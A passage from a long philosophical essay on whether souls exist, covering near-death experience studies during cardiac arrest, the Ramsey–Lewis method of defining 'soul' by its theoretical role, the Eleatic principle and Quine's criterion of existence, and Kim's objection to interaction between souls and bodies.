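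Only 22 percent of the cardiac arrests took place in wards where the researchers had installed shelves, and neither of those two patients had been in a room with one. The study therefore never tested whether someone who seemed to look down from the ceiling could see a hidden picture.

One of the two was too ill for another interview. The other, a 57-year-old man, remembered an automated voice saying "shock the patient", and then looking down from a corner of the room at himself, a nurse and a stocky bald man in blue. His medical records confirmed that staff had used a defibrillator with an automated voice. Parnia and colleagues used the machine's standard timing to estimate that he had been aware for up to three minutes when they did not expect his brain to be working.

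This is the most impressive case in the study, but there are ordinary explanations for parts of it. He could have heard the voice with his ears. He met the bald man the next day, and the meeting may have shaped his memory. He said he did not know whether the voice had really happened. His brain may also have been partly active. *Lapses of the Heart*, a study of what patients report after cardiac arrest, notes that areas with no, low and increased blood flow may exist side by side, so some neurons can keep working for a time.

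In the second study, AWARE II, researchers placed a tablet computer showing images above the patient's head during resuscitation, according to Freethink's *Study finds CPR patients may frequently have near-death experiences*. Earphones played the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes. The original plan was to include 900 to 1,500 patients, according to the Health Research Authority's *AWARE II*. *AWAreness during REsuscitation*, published in 2023 by Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, reports on 567 cardiac arrests at 25 sites. Fifty-three patients survived, and 28 gave interviews. Eleven had memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness, and six of these had what the researchers call a recalled experience of death. Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the three words.

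In *Exploring awareness in cardiac arrest studies*, Martial, Fritz, Lejeune and colleagues (2024) criticize the researchers for not discussing patients' failure to identify the picture, which was one of the study's main tests. They also say that no patient explicitly remembered hearing the words. Apple, pear and banana are among the first fruits people think of, so the one correct answer may have been a guess.

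Parnia and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the patients' brains. They found some normal activity as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, and think it may be a sign of lucid experience. If so, this supports Ayer's explanation, because the patients' brains were working when they had the experiences. But the team obtained interpretable recordings from only 53 of the 567 patients, as Greyson (2024) notes in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity*. Martial and colleagues point out that the experiences may instead have occurred before the arrest or during recovery. The patients' descriptions may also be unreliable, since *Near-death experiences after cardiac arrest*, a review of 11 interview studies, reports that descriptions tended to follow the wording of the questionnaires.

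The hidden pictures could test for a soul that can leave the body and see without eyes, but not the Nyaya view, on which a soul without a body knows nothing, or property dualism, which does not imply that anything leaves the body. The negative result is weak evidence even against a soul that can leave and see, because most of the 28 people interviewed had no near-death experience, and a soul near the ceiling might not look at a tablet. A dualist can reasonably say this once, but Antony Flew warned in 1950 that a believer who answers every failed test with another qualification may end up with a claim that no longer differs from its denial. If souls leave the body but never notice anything we could check, we should expect to observe the same things as if they never left.

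A positive result would have been much stronger evidence. If several patients had correctly described pictures that nobody in the room could see, it would have been hard to explain how an oxygen-starved brain did this with its ordinary senses. But this still would not have shown that souls exist. The brain might have some unknown way of receiving information, or whatever saw the pictures from near the ceiling might be an unfamiliar kind of matter. And since every patient interviewed had been revived, the result would not have shown whether the mind survives a death that doctors cannot reverse.

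### A positive claim from 2026

Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum evidence of nonlocal consciousness during clinical death*, report that patients took in information during cardiac arrest. At the 13 hospitals they worked with in Britain and Spain, 2,418 patients had an arrest and 677 survived, of whom 142 made up the final sample. Two minutes into each arrest, a speaker began playing up to five sounds for 20 seconds each. It played natural sounds, such as waves or birdsong, to one group and newly composed melodies to two others. Survivors later listened to ten sounds and said which they thought they had perceived during the arrest.

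A quantum computer chose which sounds to play. For two of the groups, it used entangled qubits, whose measured values are correlated in a way classical physics cannot explain. For the third group, which heard melodies, it used unentangled qubits. Escolà-Gascón and colleagues report that recall was better with entanglement and that the third group did no better than chance.

This design is weaker than a hidden picture as a test for a soul that leaves the body. Anyone in the room could hear the sounds, so a patient with a little remaining hearing could have remembered them even if no soul left the body. It is also unclear why entanglement should matter, since a speaker produces the same sound waves however a computer picked the melody. The hospitals took part anonymously, which makes it harder for other researchers to check the records.

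Escolà-Gascón and colleagues also report that bodily measurements, including brain oxygen and blood chemistry, accounted for up to 56.8 percent of the variation in recall. One would expect a connection that strong if the brain was doing the remembering, but they also found that recall briefly became more lucid as brain oxygen fell, which is surprising on that view. They concede that theories like theirs cannot yet determine whether consciousness continues after death or the brain has some unknown way of getting information.

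## Defining the soul by its role in a theory

Anyone who tests for a soul needs a theory of what souls do, and that theory may be enough to give the word "soul" a meaning. Physicists defined the electron by its role in a theory, not by pointing at one or choosing a single test for it. The neutrino is a clearer example. In one kind of radioactive decay, some energy seemed to disappear, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unknown particle was carrying it away. Nobody detected the particle until 1956, but physicists could argue before then about whether neutrinos existed because they agreed on what a neutrino would do.

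### The Ramsey–Lewis method

Frank Ramsey had the basic idea, and David Lewis turned it into a way of defining words. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains it with a detective story. The guests at a country house gather in the drawing room, and the detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and X fired three shots through the French windows. The guests have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, but they can follow the story. The names get their meaning in four steps:

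1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence.
2. Replace each new name with a variable, which works like a blank to be filled in.
3. Say that something fills the blanks. Here, there are three people who did all these things. Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory.
4. Define each name as whatever fills its blank. "X" means the person who gave someone the lead pipe, fired the shots and did everything else in X's part of the story.

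For a theory *T* with one new term *t*, the steps are:

1. *T*[*t*]
2. *T*[*x*]
3. ∃*x* *T*[*x*], which means that there is at least one *x* of which the theory is true
4. *t* = the one and only *x* such that *T*[*x*]

If the guests later learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that nobody else did, they have to conclude that X is Plum. This conclusion follows from what "X" means and what Plum did, not from a preference for simpler explanations.

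Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, requires only that we already understand the other words in the theory. These words need not refer to observable things, so the method does not depend on the failed verification principle. But as Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, points out, some of them must get their meaning from outside the theory. Suppose a healer says that souls give off "astral energy", and explains that astral energy is what souls give off. If we replace both terms with variables, we are left with the claim that something gives off something, which a lamp giving off light would make true.

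### A small theory of the soul

We can apply the method to a woman named Anna. A dualist might hold this theory:

1. Anna's soul has her experiences.
2. Her senses affect it, and it moves her limbs.
3. It has no spatial parts.
4. It goes on existing after her body dies.

Joining the clauses and replacing "Anna's soul" with a variable gives the Ramsey sentence: there is something that has Anna's experiences, is affected by her senses, moves her limbs, has no spatial parts, and continues to exist after her body dies. "Anna's soul" then means the one thing that meets all these conditions.

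The Ramsey sentence does not contain the word "soul", so anyone who understands "experience", "limb", "part" and "body" can understand it, even if they think it is false. This answers the charge that "soul" is a meaningless word like "flurbit". The definition leaves open what a soul is in itself, just as Pauli's description of the neutrino left open what a neutrino is in itself.

### What fills the role

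If we remove clauses 3 and 4, the remaining clauses describe something that has Anna's experiences, is affected by her senses and moves her limbs. Her brain may fit this description. Most interactionists already accept that the brain satisfies clause 2, because they think the senses affect the soul through the brain and the soul moves the limbs through it. They disagree with physicalists about whether the brain also satisfies clause 1.

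Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong argued in this way about mental states, such as pain. Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, compares a mental state to the unlocked state of a bicycle lock. We know that a lock is unlocked if someone has set the right combination and it will open with a gentle pull. If we take it apart, we may find a row of slotted discs, and discover that setting the combination lines up the slots and that the lock opens when they are lined up. Being unlocked, for this lock, simply *is* having its slots lined up. The argument about the mind has the same form:

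1. Pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role. For example, injury typically causes it, and it typically causes wincing and a wish for it to stop.
2. A certain state of the brain plays that role.
3. So pain is that state of the brain.

Lewis says the first premise leaves open whether experiences are neural states or "pulsations of ectoplasm". He relies on science to support the second premise. In 1966 he assumed that scientists can in principle explain every physical event in physical terms, and concluded that nothing non-physical could cause wincing.

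According to *Problems with Lewis' argument for the identity theory* (2012), Lewis argues for a weak version of this assumption and then uses a stronger one. He does seem to move from the claim that we never *need* a non-physical explanation of a physical event to the claim that non-physical things have no physical effects at all. If two people push a stalled car that either could have moved alone, we can explain why it moved by mentioning only one of them, but the other person still pushed it.

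Epiphenomenalists reject the first premise. If causing behavior is part of the definition of pain, then their view that pain causes nothing physical is a contradiction, and Lewis accepts this consequence. They can reply that "pain" means a certain feeling, whatever it causes. The same disagreement arises over the word "experiences" in clause 1 of the soul theory. Lewis would define experiences by their causes and effects, while many dualists think we understand the word by having experiences.

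Physicalists also have trouble stating the causal roles. Armstrong's short formula defined a mental state as a state of a person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, objects that most beliefs have no typical behavior. Two people who believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may act quite differently, depending on their other beliefs and desires. Even if a quiz show offered them a million dollars for the right answer, one might answer wrongly because she thinks the money would corrupt her. Lewis's version can avoid this objection because he defines all the mental states together, as the detective does with X, Y and Z. A belief is then whatever combines with desires and other beliefs in the right way to produce behavior.

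Even if pain is a brain state, that does not settle what has the pain. Armstrong's formula refers to "a state of the person", and the person might be the brain or the whole animal. But neither could be a soul as the small theory describes it, since brains and animals have spatial parts and do not outlast the body.

Clauses 3 and 4 make this theory dualist. A dualist who dropped them would need a separate argument that a brain cannot have experiences, such as the one Howard Robinson gives. Nobody can show that a soul exists by adding clauses to the definition of "soul", just as the detective cannot convict Plum by adding details to the story.

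Clauses 3 and 4 do not quite guarantee that whatever fills the role is non-physical. As far as physicists know, an electron has no parts, and the electrons in Anna's brain will still exist after her death. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm took seriously the idea that a person might be a tiny particle somewhere in the brain. The four clauses do not rule out that a single electron has Anna's experiences, though this is very hard to believe. A dualist who wants to exclude this possibility has to add that the soul is non-physical, and explain what that means.

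### If nothing fills the role, or too many things do

Suppose that nobody did everything the detective says X did. Lewis says that "X" then names nobody, just as "the moon of Venus" names nothing. That phrase still has a meaning, since we know what would count as a moon of Venus. The same is true of "phlogiston", which eighteenth-century chemists used for a substance they thought burning things gave off. We have to understand the word to say that no such substance exists.

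If nothing satisfies the four clauses, "Anna's soul" is meaningful but refers to nothing, and a physicalist can truthfully say that Anna has no soul.

Lewis thinks a name also fails if two or more things fit the theory equally well. "The moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. On this view, if Strawson's thousand immaterial souls all satisfied Anna's theory, "Anna's soul" would, oddly, name none of them, and the theory would be false because there were too many souls.

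Rudolf Carnap preferred to say the name would refer to one of the things that fit, with nothing to determine which. Lewis replied that we can reasonably expect a good scientific theory to fit only one thing or set of things. For example, biologists who posit a hormone can check that a gland secretes only one substance with the right effects. Dualists have no comparable check. They could define the general term "a soul" instead of the name "Anna's soul", which would let the theory be true of a thousand things at once, but Strawson's question would remain.

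### When a definition is imprecise

The detective might get one detail wrong. If the story says Y went to the attic at 11:17, but Y actually went at 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody. It would still be silly to conclude that "Y" names nobody, so Lewis allows a name to refer to whatever comes closest to fitting the theory, provided that it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close.

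For everyday words about the mind, he suggests that *most* of what people commonly believe about a mental state must be true of it. Under this rule, an immaterial subject that died with the body would satisfy three of the soul theory's four clauses and count as a soul. A brain would satisfy at most two, so it would not count. But an invisible, partless, everlasting thing that moved Anna's limbs and felt nothing would also satisfy three, and hardly anyone would call it her soul.

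Papineau objects to giving every assumption equal weight. He sorts a theory's assumptions into those that are definitely part of a word's definition, those that definitely are not, and those that perhaps are. For example, atoms are by definition the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, but it may be unclear whether having a nucleus is also part of the definition. This does not matter in practice, because the things that satisfy the definite part do have nuclei, so the word refers to the same things either way.

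The imprecision matters when something satisfies the definite part of a definition but nothing satisfies all of it. Scientists once thought heat and electricity were both fluids. They were wrong about both, but we now say that electricity exists and that caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, does not. Papineau doubts that any principle explains the difference. He suspects that scientists who wanted to continue a tradition kept its terms, while those who wanted to break with it said the things it described did not exist.

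"Soul" seems to be imprecise in this way. Almost everyone agrees that a soul has a person's experiences, so clause 1 is part of the definition. Clauses 3 and 4 are less certain, since Epicurus thought that the soul was made of atoms and perished with the body. If Anna's brain has her experiences and nothing satisfies all four clauses, one physicalist may say that she has no soul and another that her soul is her brain. They could agree about every fact and differ only about how to use the word. In practice, most physicalists are happy to say that they have a mind, but fewer say that they have a soul, much as scientists kept the word "electricity" but dropped "caloric".

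Papineau's remedy is to make the definition more precise. If "soul" means something non-physical, a brain cannot be a soul, and the question of whether souls exist has a definite answer to the extent that "non-physical" has a definite meaning.

Like dualists, physicalists who define mental states by their roles have to accept that investigation could undermine their definitions. For example, some psychologists model the mind as a network of simple connected units, and some philosophers have argued that these networks contain nothing with the internal structure people ordinarily ascribe to beliefs. If they are right, Papineau thinks, it may be indeterminate whether there are any beliefs.

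### The charge of explanatory poverty

A theory can define a word without giving anyone a reason to believe that the thing it describes exists. Pauli had a reason to believe in the neutrino because it explained where the missing energy went, but many critics think that the soul explains nothing.

Paul Churchland, a leading physicalist, compared what neuroscientists can say about the brain with what dualists can say about the soul. Neuroscientists can describe nerve cells, the connections between them and the chemicals that act on them, and use this knowledge to explain how drugs and injuries change people. He complained that dualists had told us nothing comparable about the "internal constitution of mind-stuff" or the laws that govern it. Moreland reports that Ian Ravenscroft considers this the most serious objection to substance dualism, and that he wrote in 2018 that physicalist theories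 have "vastly more explanatory power".

The small theory of Anna's soul implies that when something pricks her finger, she may feel it and pull her hand away. It does not imply that alcohol will slur her speech, or that she will stop forming new memories if a surgeon removes certain parts of her temporal lobes, as happened to an American patient in 1953. A dualist can add that the soul needs those parts of the brain to form memories, but this addition only describes what doctors discovered, whereas Pauli's theory gave physicists something new to look for.

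Churchland asked dualists what the soul is made of and what laws it obeys. The first question is less fair to those who, like Descartes, think the soul has no parts. The question about laws still applies to them, because a thing without parts can obey exact laws, as electrons do.

In one example, Churchland used a theory of color vision to predict an unfamiliar experience. On this theory, the visual system registers color on opposed scales, including one from blue to yellow and another from green to red. Staring at yellow for a while tires the system and shifts it toward blue. Churchland inferred that someone who then looks at a black surface should see a blue as dark as black, a color that no ordinary surface could have. Many people who try this report seeing such a color.

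Moreland replies that researchers had to ask people what they saw, and that property dualists could make the same prediction by interviewing people about the color. He is right that the prediction does not refute dualism, since a dualist can accept the theory of color vision and add that the experience is non-physical. But interviewing people who have already seen the color would not be a prediction. Churchland predicted what people would see, before anyone asked them, from a theory of how the visual system works.

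### Moreland's reply

Moreland's main answer is that most dualists don't offer the soul as a rival to neuroscience. Many believe they are directly aware of it. When dualists do posit a soul to explain something, he says, the question is usually philosophical, such as why a person's experiences at one moment belong together, how people can act freely, or what makes someone the same person over time. He therefore thinks it is irrelevant that dualists do not explain memory loss.

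Feser (2009) gives a related answer to Churchland. If an argument for an immaterial mind is sound, it proves that such a mind exists, even if we can say little about its nature, so nobody is merely postulating one. This is right as far as it goes, since someone who hears knocking from inside a locked room may know that somebody is there without knowing who it is. But the answer depends entirely on the arguments, and a reader who finds a gap in them can still ask Churchland's question.

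William Lycan, a materialist, agrees with part of this defence. Moreland quotes him as writing that Cartesian minds "are not explanatory posits at all", but are known "from the inside". Lycan also argues in *Giving Dualism Its Due* that nobody has made a convincing case against substance dualism.

Moreland adds that findings about the brain often fit several views equally well. Suppose damage to certain cells, called mirror neurons, makes a person unable to feel empathy. A physicalist can say empathy is the firing of those cells. A property dualist can say it is a non-physical state of the brain that depends on the firing, and a substance dualist can say it is a state of the soul that depends on the firing while the soul is in a body. Moreland thinks no observation could decide between these accounts. On this view, brain scans can neither refute nor support dualism.

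Moreland nevertheless thinks dualists made a successful prediction in one case. Jeffrey Schwartz and Rebecca Gladding, who published a book on the subject in 2011, treated people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to pause when they felt an urge, such as to wash their hands, and choose to think about something else. Moreland reports that their theory included a soul with free will, and that scans after several weeks showed the improvement they had predicted in the affected parts of the brain. But physicalists also expect practice to change the brain, so by Moreland's own reasoning about mirror neurons, the result fits all three views.

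He also argues that a few unexplained findings should not overturn a well-supported theory. From 1869 to 1933, chemists kept a rule about how certain compounds react even though reactions with hydrogen bromide sometimes violated it, and they eventually found the reason. Moreland accepts that enough exceptions would have justified giving up the rule. But he thinks no number of unexplained findings about the brain would justify giving up dualism, because such findings have little to do with why people believe it. If so, the results from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder should not count for much in favor of dualism either.

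### Whether the soul is still a theoretical entity

Lewis's 1970 paper distinguishes theoretical terms from theoretical entities. A theoretical *term* is a word that a theory introduces, and it may name something we already know in another way. A theoretical *entity* is something we believe in only because some theory posits it. In the detective's story, "X" is a theoretical term, but Plum, whom it names, is not a theoretical entity, because the guests already know him from dinner.

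So dualists who say they are directly aware of the soul can still define "soul" by its role. But they give up the claim that it is a theoretical entity like the neutrino, and they lose the kind of support that predictions gave Pauli's hypothesis. They must rely on self-awareness instead. It may show them that something has Anna's experiences (clause 1), but it is hard to see how it could show them that this thing has no parts or will outlive her body.

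Dualists who posit the soul to explain philosophical facts still treat it as a theoretical entity, so we can ask how well it explains them. When Anna sees lightning while hearing rain, the sight and the sound seem to belong to a single experience. A dualist may explain this by saying that a single thing without parts has both. But surgeons have sometimes treated epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. If researchers briefly show such a patient a word on the left side of a screen, the patient may say that there was no word and yet use the left hand to pick out the object it names. The dualist then needs to explain why cutting nerve fibres seems to disrupt the unity of experience. Perhaps the soul still has all the experiences, but the half of the brain that controls speech cannot report some of them. That is a claim about how the soul and brain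 work together, so a dualist who makes it is competing with neuroscientists.

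## Whether only what has effects is real

Some philosophers hold that only what has effects is real. This view is called the Eleatic principle, after a character in Plato's dialogue *Sophist*. It implies that a soul that never affected anything would not exist, however well someone had defined it. A dualist who explains how the soul and the brain work together at least describes a soul that has effects.

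### From Plato to Armstrong

The character, a visitor from Elea, a Greek city in southern Italy, considers materialists who believe only in what they can touch. They would admit that some people are just and that justice makes a difference to those people's souls, although nobody can touch justice. The visitor therefore offers them a looser test: a thing is real if it has any power to affect something else or to be affected, however slightly and even if only once.

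Plato's visitor used the test to get materialists to believe in more things. In 1978 David Armstrong used a similar test to argue for believing in fewer, and his targets included timeless propositions and abstract classes. Pet (2020), in *A Critique of Pure Existence*, quotes his argument, which has three steps:

1. A realm of things in space and time certainly exists, since it includes our bodies.
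2. If something outside that realm never acts on anything in it, we have no compelling reason to postulate it.
3. Occam's razor then tells us not to postulate it.

Some scholars credit the principle's name to Graham Oddie, who used it in the title of *Armstrong on the eleatic principle and abstract entities* (1982). Cowling's *Advice for Eleatics* credits Armstrong instead.

### Versions of the principle

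Philosophers have stated the principle in several ways that give different results:

- Only what has effects is real.
- Only what could have effects is real.
- Only what can affect something or be affected is real.
- Only what has effects on us is real.

The third version, Plato's, might exclude almost nothing, because the visitor goes on to suggest that being known is a way of being affected. If so, a child who learns about the number seven affects it. But learning changes the child, not the number, much as a man becomes an uncle without changing when his sister has a baby. To exclude anything, the third version can't count such cases as being affected.

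Pet defends a relative of the fourth version, on which something exists if and only if it is "causally connected to me". Because "me" refers to whoever is speaking, what exists might seem to depend on the speaker. Pet recognizes this and argues that the choice of word is deliberate. Distant objects raise another difficulty. Boyce, in *Mathematical Application and the No Confirmation Thesis*, reports Mark Colyvan's point that we have evidence for objects outside our light cone, which are so far away that their light could not have reached us. Astronomers have no reason to think that galaxies stop at the limit of what we can see.

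### What exists and what we may believe

Cowling asks us to imagine a particle that has no mass or charge, that no instrument could detect, and that plays no causal role in this or any other possible world. Most people would say that such a particle could exist but that nobody has any reason to believe in it. A strict defender of the Eleatic principle says that it could not exist.

Armstrong's three steps support only the more modest answer, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe. If a critic shows that souls have no effects, Armstrong's argument gives us a reason not to believe in them, but it does not show that they don't exist.

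### Colyvan's objections

Colyvan (1998), in *Can the Eleatic Principle be Justified?*, treats the principle as a rule about belief, on which we are justified in believing only in things that can cause changes in the world. He says that without a supporting argument, the principle merely states a version of physicalism. He examines the arguments for it and finds problems with each. In Cowling's summary, the arguments from parsimony and from explanation rely on claims at least as controversial as the principle.

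The argument from parsimony is that we should not believe in more things than we need. This counts against numbers only if we do not need them, and many philosophers think we do.

According to the argument from explanation, we should believe in unobserved things only if they help to explain what we observe, and only causes explain anything. Colyvan denies that all explanations are causal. *The Eleatic and the Indispensabilist* (Marcus 2015) discusses one of his examples, which is about the weather. At any moment there are two points on opposite sides of the Earth with exactly the same temperature and pressure. A meteorologist could trace the causes of the weather at both points without explaining why there must always be such a pair. The explanation is a theorem of topology, which does not cause anything.

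Marcus replies that the theorem concerns continuous functions on a sphere, so it implies nothing about weather until someone adds causal facts about the atmosphere. The only non-causal things left in the explanation are mathematical objects, whose existence was already in dispute. He replies similarly about light, which follows a curved path near a massive star. Colyvan considers this a matter of geometry, but Marcus thinks we can regard space-time as a physical thing that the star's mass causes to curve.

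Marcus is right that these examples do not force anyone to believe in non-causal things outside mathematics. He is less convincing when he suggests that the explanation of the matching points is causal once we include the atmosphere. Even if all the causes of today's weather had been different, there would still have been two matching points.

Another argument for the Eleatic principle is that if we can know about a thing only through causal contact with it, we could never know about things that have no effects, so we should not believe in them. Cowling argues that this cannot support the principle. If reality consisted of several realms with no causal contact between them, each full of things that act on one another, the Eleatic principle would imply that the things in every realm are real, but the argument from knowledge would imply that we should reject every realm except our own. Colyvan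 makes the related objection that arguments of this kind are too centered on human beings.

### How a defender should state it

Cowling states the Eleatic principle as the claim that, necessarily, something exists if and only if it is causally active. He does not accept the principle but tries to give the best possible advice to people who do, and he addresses two problems.

The first is a regress. If causation is a relation that really exists, it must be causally active too. It would then need its own causal relations, which would need further ones, without end. Cowling advises defenders to treat causation as part of the vocabulary we need for describing the world. We also need the word "not", for example, without taking it to name a thing.

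The second problem is that things can exist while doing nothing. Suppose a universe contains only three particles, which exert forces on one another. If two of them collide and cease to exist, the third has nothing left to act on. If a thing had to be active at every moment of its existence, the third particle would cease to exist too, merely because it was alone. Cowling therefore recommends asking only whether a thing *could* cause something or be caused.

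Numbers and sets still fail this test, because people who believe in them usually think they could not cause anything or be caused. A soul that happens to do nothing may pass, and Cowling accepts that epiphenomenal souls are compatible with this form of the principle, but adds that one can still reject them as unnecessary.

He also offers an argument for the principle, which he directs at people who already accept its first premise:

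1. A property's causal role makes it the property it is.
2. So every property has a causal role.
3. Every object has at least one property.
4. An object with a causally active property is causally active.
5. So every object is causally active.

Someone who believes in numbers might reject step 3 because, as Cowling suggests, numbers may have no properties of the relevant kind. Many dualists would reject step 1 because they think a pain is a pain because of how it feels. They object to Lewis's definition of pain by its causes and effects for the same reason.

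### Quine's rule

W. V. Quine, whose slogan was "no entity without identity", proposed a way to decide what to believe in that does not mention causes. Marcus reconstructs his argument about numbers as follows:

1. We should believe the theory that best accounts for our sense experience.
2. If we believe a theory, we must believe in everything it is committed to.
3. A theory is committed to the things it *quantifies over*, which are the things that its statements of the form "there is a…" or "every…" are about once we put it into standard logic.
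4. The theory that best accounts for our sense experience quantifies over mathematical objects.
5. So we should believe that mathematical objects exist.

Coulomb's law illustrates the fourth step. It gives the force *F* between two particles with charges *q*₁ and *q*₂ at a distance *r*:

*F* = *k*|*q*₁*q*₂| / *r*²

Here *k* is a fixed number. When Marcus puts the law into standard logic, it quantifies over both particles and numbers, so both pass Quine's test. Numbers fail the causal test because, unlike charged particles, they don't attract or repel anything.

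Defenders of the causal test can say that numbers are only useful instruments for describing particles. Quine's followers call this double-talk, because it means asserting a theory and then taking back part of what it implies. But they seem to do something similar. Physicists often describe two masses joined by a spring in terms of the system's center of mass, where there may be nothing. Quine's followers reply that our *best* theory would not mention such points. Marcus suspects that they prefer such a theory because a center of mass has no causal powers.

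Boyce raises a different doubt about the argument for numbers. He argues that the pure mathematics scientists use gives them no reason to expect any observation beyond those their non-mathematical assumptions already support. If so, successful predictions confirm what physicists believe about particles but not their belief in numbers. Numbers would then be like a soul that makes no difference to what anyone should expect. Marcus also believes in numbers, but for reasons within mathematics, and he recommends the causal test only for empirical science.

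Quine's rule identifies what a theory is committed to even when the theory is false. The theory of caloric is committed to caloric, and the small theory of Anna's soul is committed to a soul, because its Ramsey sentence begins "there is something that has Anna's experiences". These commitments alone don't justify believing in either. Quine's rule supports belief in souls only if the theory that best accounts for our experience includes them.

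### Four cases

We can now compare the tests using four examples:

- the number seven
- an interacting soul, which the senses affect and which moves a person's limbs
- an epiphenomenal pain, which an injury causes and which causes nothing, physical or mental
- a soul that acts only on other souls, none of which affects a body

| Case | Has effects? | Could have effects? | Affects something or is affected? | Has effects on us? | Passes Quine's rule? |
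|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number seven | No | No | No, unless being known counts | No | Yes, if our best theory needs numbers |
| Interacting soul | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if our best theory includes it |
| Epiphenomenal pain | No | Perhaps | Yes, because an injury causes it | No | Yes, if our best theory has to mention experiences |
| Soul that acts only on souls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if we are among those souls | Only if our best theory includes it |

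The interacting soul is defined as something that moves limbs, so it would pass every causal test for being real. The Eleatic principle therefore gives no reason to reject such a soul until somebody shows that nothing non-physical moves limbs, though the definition does not show that one exists.

The answer for the pain is "perhaps" because it depends on why the pain has no effects. If the laws of nature merely happen to give pains no effects, pains could have had some under different laws. If a pain could not cause anything under any laws, the answer is no. Even then, the pain passes Cowling's preferred test because an injury causes it.

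### Adding causal closure

Critics who want to use the principle against everything non-physical need further premises. One is causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The full argument might run:

1. Only what has physical effects is real.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. No physical event has both a sufficient physical cause and a non-physical cause.
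4. So nothing non-physical has physical effects.
5. So nothing non-physical is real.

Step 3 is necessary because an event can have more than one sufficient cause, as when two people push a stalled car that either could move alone. Even if steps 2 and 3 are true, the conclusion still depends on the word "physical" in step 1. The Eleatic principle requires only effects of some kind, so a soul that acted only on other souls would satisfy it.

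A critic could defend step 1 with Armstrong's argument that we have no reason to postulate things that never act on anything in space and time. But that would show only that we should not believe in such souls. To conclude that there are none, the critic has to assume that whatever has no physical effects does not exist. That assumption is already close to physicalism, so Colyvan's demand for an argument applies especially to it.

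### A pain that does nothing

The epiphenomenal pain is harder to dismiss. Armstrong's argument concerns things we might postulate, as Pauli postulated the neutrino, but a man with a toothache feels his pain rather than postulating it to explain why he is holding his jaw. If the Eleatic principle implies that there is no such pain, he has more reason to reject the principle than to doubt that he is in pain.

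A defender of the principle could apply it only to things we know about by inference. The toothache would then be exempt, but Foster could claim the same exemption for the soul, since he thought each of us is directly aware of being a subject.

Epiphenomenalists also have trouble explaining how we know our own pains. If the toothache has no effects, it does not cause the man to believe that his tooth hurts. His brain produces the belief, and it would do the same in a zombie that felt nothing, so it is hard to see why the belief counts as knowledge rather than a lucky guess. An epiphenomenalist can reply that the pain is itself part of the man's awareness, so he does not need an effect of the pain to know about it, as he would need smoke to know about a distant fire.

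This reply is more plausible for a pain he has now than for one he remembers. Next week, traces in his brain will make him believe that he had a toothache, and on the epiphenomenalist's view the pain did nothing to produce those traces. Many people will be more confident that they can remember their pains than that pains have no effects, and will conclude that epiphenomenalism is false. They need not also conclude that pains are physical, because interactionists believe that a non-physical pain can send the man to the dentist.

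## Whether a non-physical soul could act on a body

If a non-physical pain sends a man to the dentist, something non-physical moves his legs. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul, "being as it is merely a conscious substance", could direct the "animal spirits", the fine fluid that people then thought ran through the nerves. McKay quotes her letter in *Problems with the “Problems” with Psychophysical Causation*.

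Her question can lead to three objections: that souls and bodies are too unlike to affect each other, that nothing could pair a soul with one body rather than another, and that a soul could not move matter without breaking the laws of physics. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, complain that philosophers often confuse the first objection with the third. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, a soul inside a brain would be easy to pair with that brain, but it might still break a law of physics.

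### Do causes have to resemble their effects?

Elisabeth's worry made sense on Descartes's view that bodies act by pushing one another, because a soul that takes up no space has no surface to push with. Physicists gave up that view after Newton. Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, explains that they now describe matter as fields, which overlap instead of colliding. One field directly affects another only if it appears in the equations for how the other changes. A soul would meet a similar condition if its decisions affected how matter in the brain moves, even if the soul did not resemble that matter.

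A critic may still ask by what mechanism a soul could act on a body. McKay replies with the example of a baseball that breaks a window. Giving the mechanism means listing the events between the throw and the breaking, such as the ball's flight and its contact with the glass. However long the list, each event directly causes the next, so requests for a further mechanism have to stop somewhere. A dualist can say that they stop where the last mental event causes the first physical one.

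This is a good reply, but physicists can do more than say that one event causes another. They can say how strongly two electrons repel each other at any distance. Dualists have no law that says which decisions produce which changes in which cells. This makes their theory incomplete, but it does not show that no such law could exist.

Epiphenomenalists think that a physical brain causes non-physical experiences, so they cannot use the objection from unlikeness against interactionists. Jaegwon Kim, one of the best-known critics of interactionism, thought the objection as it stands expresses only "a vague, inchoate dissatisfaction", and he tried to find a real argument behind it.

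### Two guns and two souls

Kim describes two guns, A and B, that go off at the same moment and kill two people, Adam and Bob. He says that gun A killed Adam and gun B killed Bob, rather than the reverse, because gun A stood at a certain distance and direction from Adam and gun B did not.

Suppose that two souls in exactly similar states decide at the same moment to raise an arm, and the arms of two exactly similar bodies go up. Kim asks what would make it true that the first soul raised the first body's arm, not how anyone could find out. The souls don't differ in character, and if they are not in space, neither is closer to one body than to the other. Kim concludes that non-spatial souls could not cause anything physical. Spackman (2013) describes a version in which two souls make the same decision but there is only one body, whose arm rises.

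His argument has two main premises:

1. One thing can cause a change in another only if there is a spatial relation between them.
2. Souls have no place in space.

Kim supports the first premise with physical examples, such as guns and their victims. University of Notre Dame's *Arguments against dualism* quotes his view that causal relations between physical things "appear to depend crucially on their spatiotemporal relations". But his examples are of things in space, so they cannot show what is possible for things outside it. If souls are not in space, the premise would also imply that one thought could not cause another in the same soul, and that a God outside space could not have created anything.

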